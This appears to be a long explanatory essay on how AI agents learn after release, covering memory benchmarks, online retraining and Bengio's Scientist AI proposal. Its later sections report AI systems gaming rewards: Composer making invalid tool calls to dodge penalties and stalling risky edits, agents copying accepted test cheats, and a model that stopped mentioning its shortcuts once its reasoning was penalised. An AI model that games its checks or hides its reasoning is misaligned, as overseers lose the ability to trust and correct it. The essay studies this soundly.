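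Developers also use success rates to choose tasks for RL. *UltraCUA* (2025) ran a computer-operating model eight times on each of more than 4,000 tasks after SFT, then trained it mainly on tasks with success rates between 40% and 80%. At a 60% success rate, eight attempts have a more than 98% chance of including both successes and failures to compare. At 5%, all eight fail about two thirds of the time.

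*HybridResearcher* (2026) does almost the opposite of Hybrid Post-Training. It selected about 700 tasks for RL from 21,000 that remained unsolved during SFT. Many of its demonstrations were successful runs by AI agents, so an unsolved task probably had no demonstration. A good switching rule therefore has to consider the available data as well as the model's performance.

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a controller that learns. A predictor estimates how much each possible interaction would teach the model and selects a batch, and the results then improve the predictor. Because the model keeps changing as it learns, the predictor has to adapt faster than the model does. A fixed M would not avoid this difficulty, since the same signal value may mean different things early and late in an agent's life.

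All these methods adjust how they update a model's weights according to the model's state, which is part of what Dupoux and colleagues want. But these updates happen during training, on tasks and demonstrations that developers have chosen.

### Changing behaviour without changing the weights

In one sense, a released AI agent can already switch between watching and acting. To find out what a function does, a coding agent can read the manual or run a test, and it can switch from one to the other without being told to. But this is only in-context learning, so unless the agent saves a note, it has to find out again in the next session.

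*MetaCtrl* (2026) adds a separate controller to a reasoning model. The controller decides whether the model should continue its train of thought, skip ahead or stop thinking, so it too controls the model's behaviour rather than its learning. Across 12 combinations of models and tests, it chose to continue in 62–87% of its decisions and to stop in no more than 8%.

| System | What it switches between | What causes the switch | Do the weights learn from both? |
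|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in use | Reading and testing | The model's own decision | No |
| Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents after training | Following an expert and repeating the route | The expert leaves | No |
| Hybrid Post-Training | SFT and RL | The model's success rate | Yes, during training |
| Proposed System M | Learning from observation and learning from action | Signals from inside the system, its body and its surroundings | Yes, during use |

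A few projects describe parts of System M as already working. *TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) presents a language model with about 400 million parameters as the first realisation of Systems A and M in a large language model. As the model trained on three kinds of text in turn, a controller that used the network's internal signals reduced the remaining forgetting by 81%. But the model learned only from text, so it had no System B to switch to, and Ganguli has not published the full mechanism. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a system that monitors a training run and makes limited corrections to it, which automates some of the work engineers now do. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) calls a monitoring component in its agent software an instance of System M, though this component intervenes in agents' work rather than choosing how a model's weights learn.

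*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) gives a reason for caution about controllers that choose what to learn from. It describes a system that altered parts of its own network and learned to predict the effects. More experiments improved its predictions, but choosing experiments by a rule meant to find informative ones worked no better than choosing at random.

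### How to recognise real switching

To switch in the proposal's sense, a system would have to move between watching and acting during use, at moments that depend on what it has learned so far, not on a timetable or an engineer's decision. The switch would also have to change how its weights learn, so that the benefit lasts after its context and notes are cleared.

Dupoux and colleagues propose testing M by how efficiently it switches in a changing environment. They would test the whole system by how many attempts it needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language as well as a child does. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, objects that such tests can't distinguish a system that controls its own learning from one that follows a preset sequence. A model that had already learned a lot about video games might learn a new one quickly without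 any switching. Kalaitzidis suggests comparing the system with versions that somebody else controls, interrupting the feedback it gets, and testing it in conditions that its training could not have prepared it for.

Kalaitzidis also argues that real autonomy would require a system to revise its own criteria for switching, which a fixed M cannot do. This standard is stricter than the proposal's own. A fixed M could still respond to what the agent has learned, just as a thermostat responds to room temperature even though its rule never changes. A fixed M might also be easier to audit, although it would work badly in situations its rules did not suit.

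A yoked design like that of the kitten carousel can make the espresso machine a fairer test. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of video, both of which show the three front switches in the first minute. In one kind, the barista then turns the machine round and shows the two back switches during the second minute. The other kind shows nothing more. An attentive agent can see at the end of the first minute whether the barista is about to turn the machine.

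| Agent | Video shows only the front | Video also shows the back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watches for one minute | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Always watches for two minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Decides after one minute | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Copies the switching times of another agent that saw a random video | 3 or 4 minutes | 2 or 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

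The agent that decides when to switch and the one that copies its switching times spend equally long watching on average. Only the first times its switches to suit the video it is seeing, so the half-minute difference between them measures the value of choosing when to switch. If an agent that chose its own switching times did no better than one that copied them, its choices would be no more useful than a preset schedule.

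The researchers could then test whether the agent had stored what it learned in its weights by clearing its context and notes and giving it the same machine again. A system that had learned from both the video and its own tests would set all five switches immediately. Today's coding agents might well pass the timing test, but because their weights are frozen, they would have to start again from the video after the reset.

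## How much large models learn after release

Most of what a released system learns is in its context and notes. An evaluator can clear these to find out what has reached the model's weights, but users normally leave them in place. Whether such a system learns "essentially nothing", as Dupoux and colleagues write, therefore depends on whether one means the weights or the whole product. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) makes the more concrete claim that finishing one task does not make a language model better at the next similar one, because nothing from the attempt survives the end of the conversation. This is usually true of the weights, but it is false for products that carry memory from one conversation to the next and for a few whose makers retrain them on users' reactions within hours.

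### Where a correction ends up

Suppose a coding agent fails to test a program because the company uses an unusual test command, and an engineer types in the right one. The correction may help for ten minutes or for years, and reach only that engineer or every customer who uses the agent.

| Where the correction goes | How long it lasts | Whom it helps | Who decides what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
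| Context, the conversation so far | Until the conversation ends or the software shortens it | That user | The user and the model, by what they write |
| Stored memory, facts that the software saves and looks up later | Until someone deletes or replaces them | Usually that user or team | The developer's software, sometimes with the user |
| Notes and skills, instructions or programs that the agent writes for itself | As long as the files exist | Anyone whose agent reads the files | The agent, sometimes after a test |
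| Weights, by retraining on usage data | Until later training overwrites it | Everyone who gets the new version | The developer |
| Weights, by updates during use | Until later updates overwrite it | One user, or everyone who shares the weights | An automatic rule that the developer wrote |

The first three routes do not change the model's weights. A saved fact or skill affects the model only if the software finds it and puts it into the model's input, so stored memory carries context from one session to the next. The last route includes test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights to the material it is working on.

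### Telling experience from ability

A strong model may do well on the fortieth task in a series without having learned anything from the first thirty-nine. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every system twice, once with its history and once starting fresh on each task. A task's difficulty for that system affects both runs, so the difference between the runs comes from experience.

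In one of their six test series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of them it saves. If it needs 12 queries when it starts fresh and 9 when it remembers earlier questions, its rewards are 0.2 and 0.4. With a maximum reward of 1,

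normalised gain = (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 25%.

The agent has then achieved a quarter of the improvement available to it. The best system in the study averaged about the same.

| System | Model | Gain from experience | Reward, compared with GPT-5.4 without history | Cost per full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.6 |
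| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Mem0, which saves and retrieves memories automatically | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.6 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.2 |

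All of these systems improved with experience, so "essentially nothing" is too strong even for models with frozen weights. In the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned something but still did worse with its history than GPT-5.4 did without any, so reward alone would be a misleading measure of learning.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did beat ACE, but Mem0 with GPT-5.4 gained as much as the full history, and the margins of error were six and nine percentage points. They have firmer evidence that systems learn some things much better than others. The top system gained most in sales forecasting and in mapping radio transmitters, where it had to remember transmitters that had gone silent. It gained hardly anything in poker, in adapting to a codebase or in comparing medical studies, where spurious correlations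 seem to have misled the agents. In the database series, the table names and formats change halfway through. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents stick to early, incorrect beliefs about the database even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

The study tested models from the spring of 2026 on series of a few dozen tasks, and it included no method that changes weights.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls the order of the tasks instead. It compares series in which later tasks can reuse parts of earlier solutions with ordinary series that don't guarantee such overlap. Memory designs differed little on the ordinary series, while the controlled series showed clearer differences in how well each design learned. On ordinary series and new tasks, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has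 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, similarly found that doing tasks in sequence generally helps, though how much varies widely by model and field.

### Memories that get in each other's way

Agents do better with some memory than with none. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 346 rounds of work, and every memory configuration beat the same software without memory. Adding a separate memory system to the agent's own notes helped less consistently. It lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons, 8 of them with agent software whose built-in notes and skills were already strong.

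Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that a form of catastrophic forgetting occurs even when lessons are kept outside the weights. New notes don't overwrite old ones, but the context has limited room for old and new experiences, so a stored lesson may never reach the model.

A model can also retrieve lessons that don't suit its current task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair code over 12 rounds and save useful instructions as skills. Restricting retrieval to skills from the same family of tasks raised the agent's average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, although the stored skills were the same. In 27 further series, separate stores scored 0.063 higher than a single shared store and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared store did slightly worse than no updates.

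Even after a lesson corrects a mistake, an agent may repeat it later. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gave agents three more tries at each of 185 tasks they had previously failed. Agents that only tried again solved 9.7% of these tasks all three times. A method that turned each mistake into a stored lesson raised this to 18.9%, but about a third of the mistakes it fixed on the first of these tries had returned by the last.

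Rechecking old cases helps an agent keep earlier fixes as it is revised. *ESCROW* (2026) describes an enterprise agent revised in four successive rounds, each based on 15 days of feedback from real use. Without a record of the cases that earlier revisions had fixed, the agent's success rate on those cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7 over the four rounds. With the record, it stayed near 0.84. The agent handled new cases about equally well either way.

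### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns by action when it starts almost from nothing. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to explore to discover the rules and even the goal. The score depends on which levels the player completes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusions about how the game as a whole worked.

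The next generation did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of up to 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and up to 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
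| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what the model could remember within a game. With its reasoning preserved, it scored nearly 100% at every effort setting. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. In its notes, the model developed a shorthand for object positions, the effects of its controls and its next planned moves.

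People who had expected AI systems to need far more experience than humans, including ARC Prize, were wrong about these games. But the improvement since GPT-5.5 came with a new model, so it mostly reflects OpenAI's training before release, which produced a model much better at learning in context. This model keeps what it learns about a game only in its notes and preserved reasoning, and its weights don't change as it plays. The games are also small and predictable. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the rules don't change during a game.

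### Retraining on users' reactions

Cursor, which updates its models on a cycle of hours rather than months, has published the most detailed accounts of a product that learns from use by updating its weights. Its code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and users usually show whether they wanted a suggestion by accepting or ignoring it within seconds.

The aim was to stop Tab from interrupting programmers with suggestions they didn't want. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, RL trained the model to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance was above a target. A simple reward can do this. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

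0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so suggesting pays only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but had to look at a fifth fewer.

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. The agent's edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The gains were modest, but Cursor had already trained the model in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues say the user is the hardest thing to simulate, so the model seems to have learned something from real use that it could not learn from its earlier training.

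It also taught the model to cheat, in two ways that Cursor has disclosed. The training discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it escape the penalty. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward.

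Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation because users who want to finish their work will object. The second case doesn't fit this argument well, because Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code. Under the reward built from users' reactions, the editing rate would have kept falling steeply.

### When the old data are gone

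A factory that trains a network to recognize machine faults has a simpler version of the problem that a language model has when it keeps training. The machines produce data continuously, and storage limits or rules may prevent the factory from keeping it all. If the network trains only on the latest data, it may forget what earlier faults looked like. Engineers can keep a sample of old data if they have the space and permission. They can also restrict changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, but this makes new tasks harder to learn.

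Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, instead use the network as a record of its own training data. After long training, the weights of certain networks come close to a weighted sum of gradients, one for each important training example. Their method, ReCL, exploits this in three steps:

1. It creates random inputs x₁ to x_m and gives each a label.
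2. It adjusts the inputs, along with coefficients λᵢ, to minimise ‖θ − Σ λᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖². Here θ stands for the network's weights, and ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) shows how its output for xᵢ would respond to a small change in each weight. If the result is close to zero, the invented inputs account for the weights and should resemble the data that produced them.
3. It mixes these inputs with the new data and trains the network on both.

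In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) applied the method to predictive maintenance at Bosch, the engineering company. Predictive maintenance means working out from a machine's data when it will need attention. They used the method first on measurements from a high-volume precision-machining process and then on a stream of live machine data, and they report large performance gains throughout. The networks in this line of work are much smaller than a language model, and the theory behind the reconstruction excludes some common components, such as the constant terms that most networks add in each layer. Unlike most language-model products, these networks keep what they learn in their weights, but engineers still decide when they train and on what data.

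### What else stands in the way

Forgetting has partial remedies, and in language models, careful training settings or training on the model's own answers can also reduce it. A network that keeps its old knowledge may still lose the ability to learn more, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by training networks on thousands of image tasks in turn, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. Among other changes, many of the networks' units had stopped responding to any input.

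Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least useful units to new random values, and networks trained this way kept learning. Utility-perturbed gradient descent, a later method that Janetzky and colleagues (2024) used for comparison, tries to deal with both problems. It estimates how useful each weight is, protects the useful ones and makes larger, noisier changes to the rest. It is hard to predict from networks this small how fast a large language model would lose plasticity under years of daily updates.

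Unreliable feedback does damage much sooner. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulations of a small language model that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Some simulations covered two weeks and others up to a year. When the model judged its own work, it improved for a while and then declined. In another version, a separate model read the user's reactions but counted polite thanks as success, and three of five simulations collapsed after the first night's training.

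A stricter reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five simulations stayed close to those that learned from the true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to the level of self-judging, apparently because the lessons, though still correct, were too few. In simulated customer service, the customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, and 80% of the lessons were failures for which they had thanked it. Across 97 two-week simulations, the share of failures among the lessons predicted final performance well (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). Real users and larger models may behave differently. Tab has an advantage over most assistants here because programmers can see the suggested code before accepting it.

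Privacy limits what a shared model can learn from one customer. A correction may contain a password or a trade secret, and *RADE* (2026) points out that people can recover memorised text from language models. ReCL depends on the same weakness, since its second step is a known attack for extracting private training data.

Giving every user separate weights would keep what the model learns from each user separate, but it would take a great deal of memory. The largest K2 model has 375 billion weights, which take up 750 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a million personal copies would need 750 million gigabytes. A server could also no longer run many users' requests through the same weights at once. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the main model stays fixed, need much less memory. An adapter with a thousandth as many weights as the K2 model would take up 750 megabytes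 per user. Kongsilp's small models learned through adapters and loaded a new one every morning. Training an adapter generally causes less forgetting than full retraining, but the model also learns less. Jackson and colleagues are exploring an intermediate option, versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work.

### Do agents have to keep learning?

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn from a long stream of their own experience instead of short, separate exchanges. Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In a Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the term "continual learning" should be unnecessary because all learning is continual.

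Their main argument is the big world hypothesis. As *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so it always seems to the agent to be changing. A driver who can remember the roads of only one city has to learn again whenever she moves to another, even if the roads in both stay the same. If the hypothesis is right, a larger model or a better simulator only postpones the problem.

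*Position* (2026) applies the argument to released products that still get a signal of how well they perform. Developers usually retrain such a system only after its performance has declined. The paper proposes a learner that determines, without human intervention, when and how to update.

The opposing view is that context, memory and regular retraining can together provide the learning a model needs after release. *RADE* argues that a deployed assistant has to learn on several timescales, and that developers should not rely on weight changes for all of them. It draws on a theory of the brain in which one system records episodes quickly and another absorbs general knowledge slowly. The paper says that a system that updates often and forgets what it used to do is changing but "not learning in the operational sense".

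ARC-AGI-3 is the best recent evidence for this second view. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people while its weights stayed fixed. The jump from 0.43% also shows that developers can greatly improve how well a model learns in use by training it better beforehand. The K2 models, which trained mostly on synthetic data, are competitive for their size, although Sutton and Javed call such data "a big mistake".

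The evidence for Sutton and Javed's view comes from longer and messier work. The systems in *Continual Learning Bench* captured at most about a quarter of the available improvement, stored lessons interfered with one another, and a third of corrected mistakes recurred. Newer models may well do better on all of this, as they did on the games. But years of experience with one company are much more to remember than one game and won't fit into any context at once, so somebody or something has to decide what to keep. The memory systems that do this now are unreliable. Cursor's results also support the view that models can learn things from real use that earlier training leaves out.

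Sutton's remark that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" goes beyond the published evidence. He credits the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the experiments by Dohare and colleagues mainly showed that a network could keep learning new tasks, which is different from remembering the old ones.

The two sides are closer in practice than in argument. Whether a developer retrains a model every few months or every five hours, the model learns from experience with people in charge. Cursor's cycle is short enough to resemble the continual learning that Sutton wants, except that Cursor's engineers define the reward and test each version before release. A fair comparison would give two copies of a current model the same year of work at one company, far more than fits in the context. One copy would keep notes, and the other would also update its weights. Both would repeat each task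 without their history, as in *Continual Learning Bench*, to show how much of their performance came from experience.

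## Whether a system that only observes is safer

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to make invalid tool calls to avoid the penalty for failing. A model that only learns to predict a fixed record has no such penalty to avoid. Some researchers conclude that very capable AI systems should learn by observation and have no goals of their own.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has developed this idea furthest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but does not pursue outcomes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made a mathematical argument for the proposal.

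### The argument step by step

1. An AI system can acquire goals nobody intended because its training rewards outcomes, or because it imitates people who have goals.
2. Almost any goal makes it useful to stay switched on, gain resources and mislead anyone who might interfere.
3. A predictor's training can avoid both sources of goals. It can reward only agreement with existing data, and treat what people write as evidence about them instead of behaviour to copy.
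4. Without goals, a predictor could cause certain serious harms only if many of its errors happened to fit together, and nothing in its training favours that pattern.
5. Such a predictor is therefore unlikely to deceive people or seek power.

Step 3 requires what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward or select a predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. This rules out RL on real-world outcomes. It also rules out less obvious feedback, such as a developer trying five versions on customers and keeping the one with the best results.

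Step 4 is the hardest to check. The 2026 paper proves that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

When untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. But nobody can currently calculate either number, and the theorem is simple if one assumes both are small.

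To show why R might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements about each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, however, the example gives much weaker support for a tiny R, because a network with one false belief, such as that agreeing with distressed people always calms them, could make most of the 10,000 errors.

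### How it would answer a question and check an agent

Suppose a leaflet says that a supplement shortens colds. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. Scientist AI would instead record that the leaflet contains this claim, and treat its truth as a separate unknown.

When a doctor asks whether the supplement works, the predictor can give a probability directly or reason through other statements. A second component, the Explainer, might suggest that the answer depends on whether the only trial was sound. If the predictor gives that a probability of 0.3, and thinks the supplement works with probability 0.8 if the trial was sound and 0.1 otherwise, its answer is

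0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

The doctor can inspect the intermediate statements as well as the answer.

The same predictor can check an agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to install a software patch. Before it does, ordinary program code called the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the patch. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, and the scaffold blocks the action if the patch increases them by at least a threshold α.

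If the patch raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds increase by 0.70, which exceeds the threshold of α = 0.5, so the scaffold blocks the patch. A patch that raises the chance from 50% to 51% increases the log-odds by only 0.04 and passes, although it also adds one percentage point of risk. Small increases can also accumulate. Ten patches that each add 0.45 to the log-odds would all pass, but together would raise a 1% chance of harm to about 48%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment.

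Nobody has built this system. The 2026 paper specifies what sorting claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't provide an algorithm for it. It also says the predictor should not start from an existing language model, since such a model has already learned to imitate people. *AI Safety* recommends independent verification and operational controls alongside the predictor.

### Cheating learned from rewards

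The case for avoiding action is stronger because reward hacking can lead to misbehavior outside the task. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat in its own RL environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Anthropic trains its products in these environments, so the result is relevant to real development, but outsiders could not repeat it exactly.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models practised on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes, such as letting a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. In one version of the experiment, the prompt included a description of the loopholes and an instruction not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes,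 but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. Control models practised on the same problems with the loopholes closed, which separates the effect of cheating from the effect of RL in general.

All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the loopholes were in the prompt, but only two did with the documents alone. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of cases across six tests, but its rate was 65% on a test of whether it would frame a colleague and averaged only about 2.4% across the other five. Its control model had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

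Training on the documents alone, before any RL, increased misbehaviour in two of the four models, an effect Anthropic had not found in its own models. The replication is therefore also evidence that observation alone can be harmful. Because the researchers supplied the loopholes in both versions of the experiment, it cannot show how often a model would find them unaided.

### Cheating that stops appearing in the reasoning

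A developer can often catch a model cheating by reading its chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can undermine this method. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

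*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) also quotes the report's findings that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 were silent, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent. Anyone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating was declining.

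In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning cheating, though two small runs are limited evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google's announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

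Golechha and colleagues got the same result without ever penalising the reasoning. In some runs they penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and those models often learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly.

The two studies show that rewarding results can produce cheating that the developer forbade, and that trying to correct the cheating can hide it. Neither compares RL with observation on the same task, so they don't measure how much safer a pure predictor would be.

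### A predictor can still imitate, plan and influence

A predictor that learned from human text has learned from people who lie, threaten and protect themselves. If asked to continue a fraudster's email, it may do so convincingly. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn in their 2025 paper that imitation could give an AI system human-like self-preservation, and that such a system would become dangerous as it grew more capable. Their argument therefore requires a predictor that learns by observation and also keeps the statement "a fraudster would write this" separate from writing the email.

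Even a perfectly honest predictor can become part of an agent. A short program can list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, and repeat. V-JEPA 2, which was trained without rewards, controls a robot arm in much this way. Bengio and colleagues accept that a whole system may be agentic even if its predictor is not, and their safety theorem does not cover deliberate misuse. The advantage of such a system is that its goal would be in code that people can read, instead of hidden in the network's weights.

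Performative prediction is a more subtle problem, in which publishing a forecast changes what it predicts. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a traffic jam if nobody publishes a forecast. When drivers hear a forecast of q, some stay at home, and the chance falls to

0.8 − 0.6q.

A published forecast of 80% would reduce the actual chance to 32%. Only a forecast of 50% would be correct after publication, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

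Publishing a forecast of whether a bank will fail can change the outcome. For example, depositors might stay calm if the published chance of failure is below 50%, in which case the bank would fail with probability 5%. If the published chance is 50% or more, they would withdraw their money and the bank would fail with probability 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate, but publishing the 99% forecast would almost certainly cause the bank to fail.

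The example also shows why Bengio and colleagues exclude feedback from deployed predictions. Suppose developers trained the predictor on the accuracy of its published forecasts. The calm forecast has an average squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the alarming one has an average squared error of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Training would therefore favour the alarming forecast, even though the developers had given the predictor no goal beyond accuracy.

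The 2025 proposal avoids this by having the system predict a world in which it does not exist or has no influence. It would forecast an 80% chance of the traffic jam, which is wrong once drivers hear it. The 2026 version treats a published forecast as an intervention, the remedy that Ortega and colleagues proposed for self-delusion. The scaffold then uses written, audited rules to choose between consistent forecasts, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. It would publish 5% for the bank. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the choice from the predictor to the scaffold. Somebody still has to decide which outcome the forecast should bring about.

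Consequence-invariance still allows some kinds of steering. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. The symmetry in their definition requires opposite pushes at 3 and −3. The predictor therefore can't steer the number towards 5, which would require pushing up at both, but it could steer the number towards 0 by pushing down at 3 and up at −3.

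### Bad conduct learned by watching

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from what they observe while in use. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

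When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents' weights never changed, so the effect came entirely from their input.

Vaid also kept the cheat the same and changed only its label, which tests whether approval matters. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. The label matters, but agents can also learn from the record how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass, and some may copy the cheat for that reason.

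Most of the effect disappeared once the earlier conversation was no longer in context. On a second problem with a blank record, agents broke the rule 70% of the time if they had met an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, and 32% of the time if their first record had also been blank. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

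These results undermine the general claim that watching is safe and only acting is dangerous. They do not refute the case for Scientist AI, because Vaid's agents acted. A predictor that read the same record would have no test to pass, and could estimate that the next agent would probably cheat. The evidence is also limited, because all the problems were programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

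### Removing dangerous material

If observed material can teach harmful behaviour, developers can try leaving it out. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot did this in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reportedly reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point increase.

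A likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. Its score on the company's test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. A model that can write software, run it and study the errors can work out some attacks it has never read about. Leaving the description of an attack out of the training data should therefore restrict a system that only observes more than one that can experiment.

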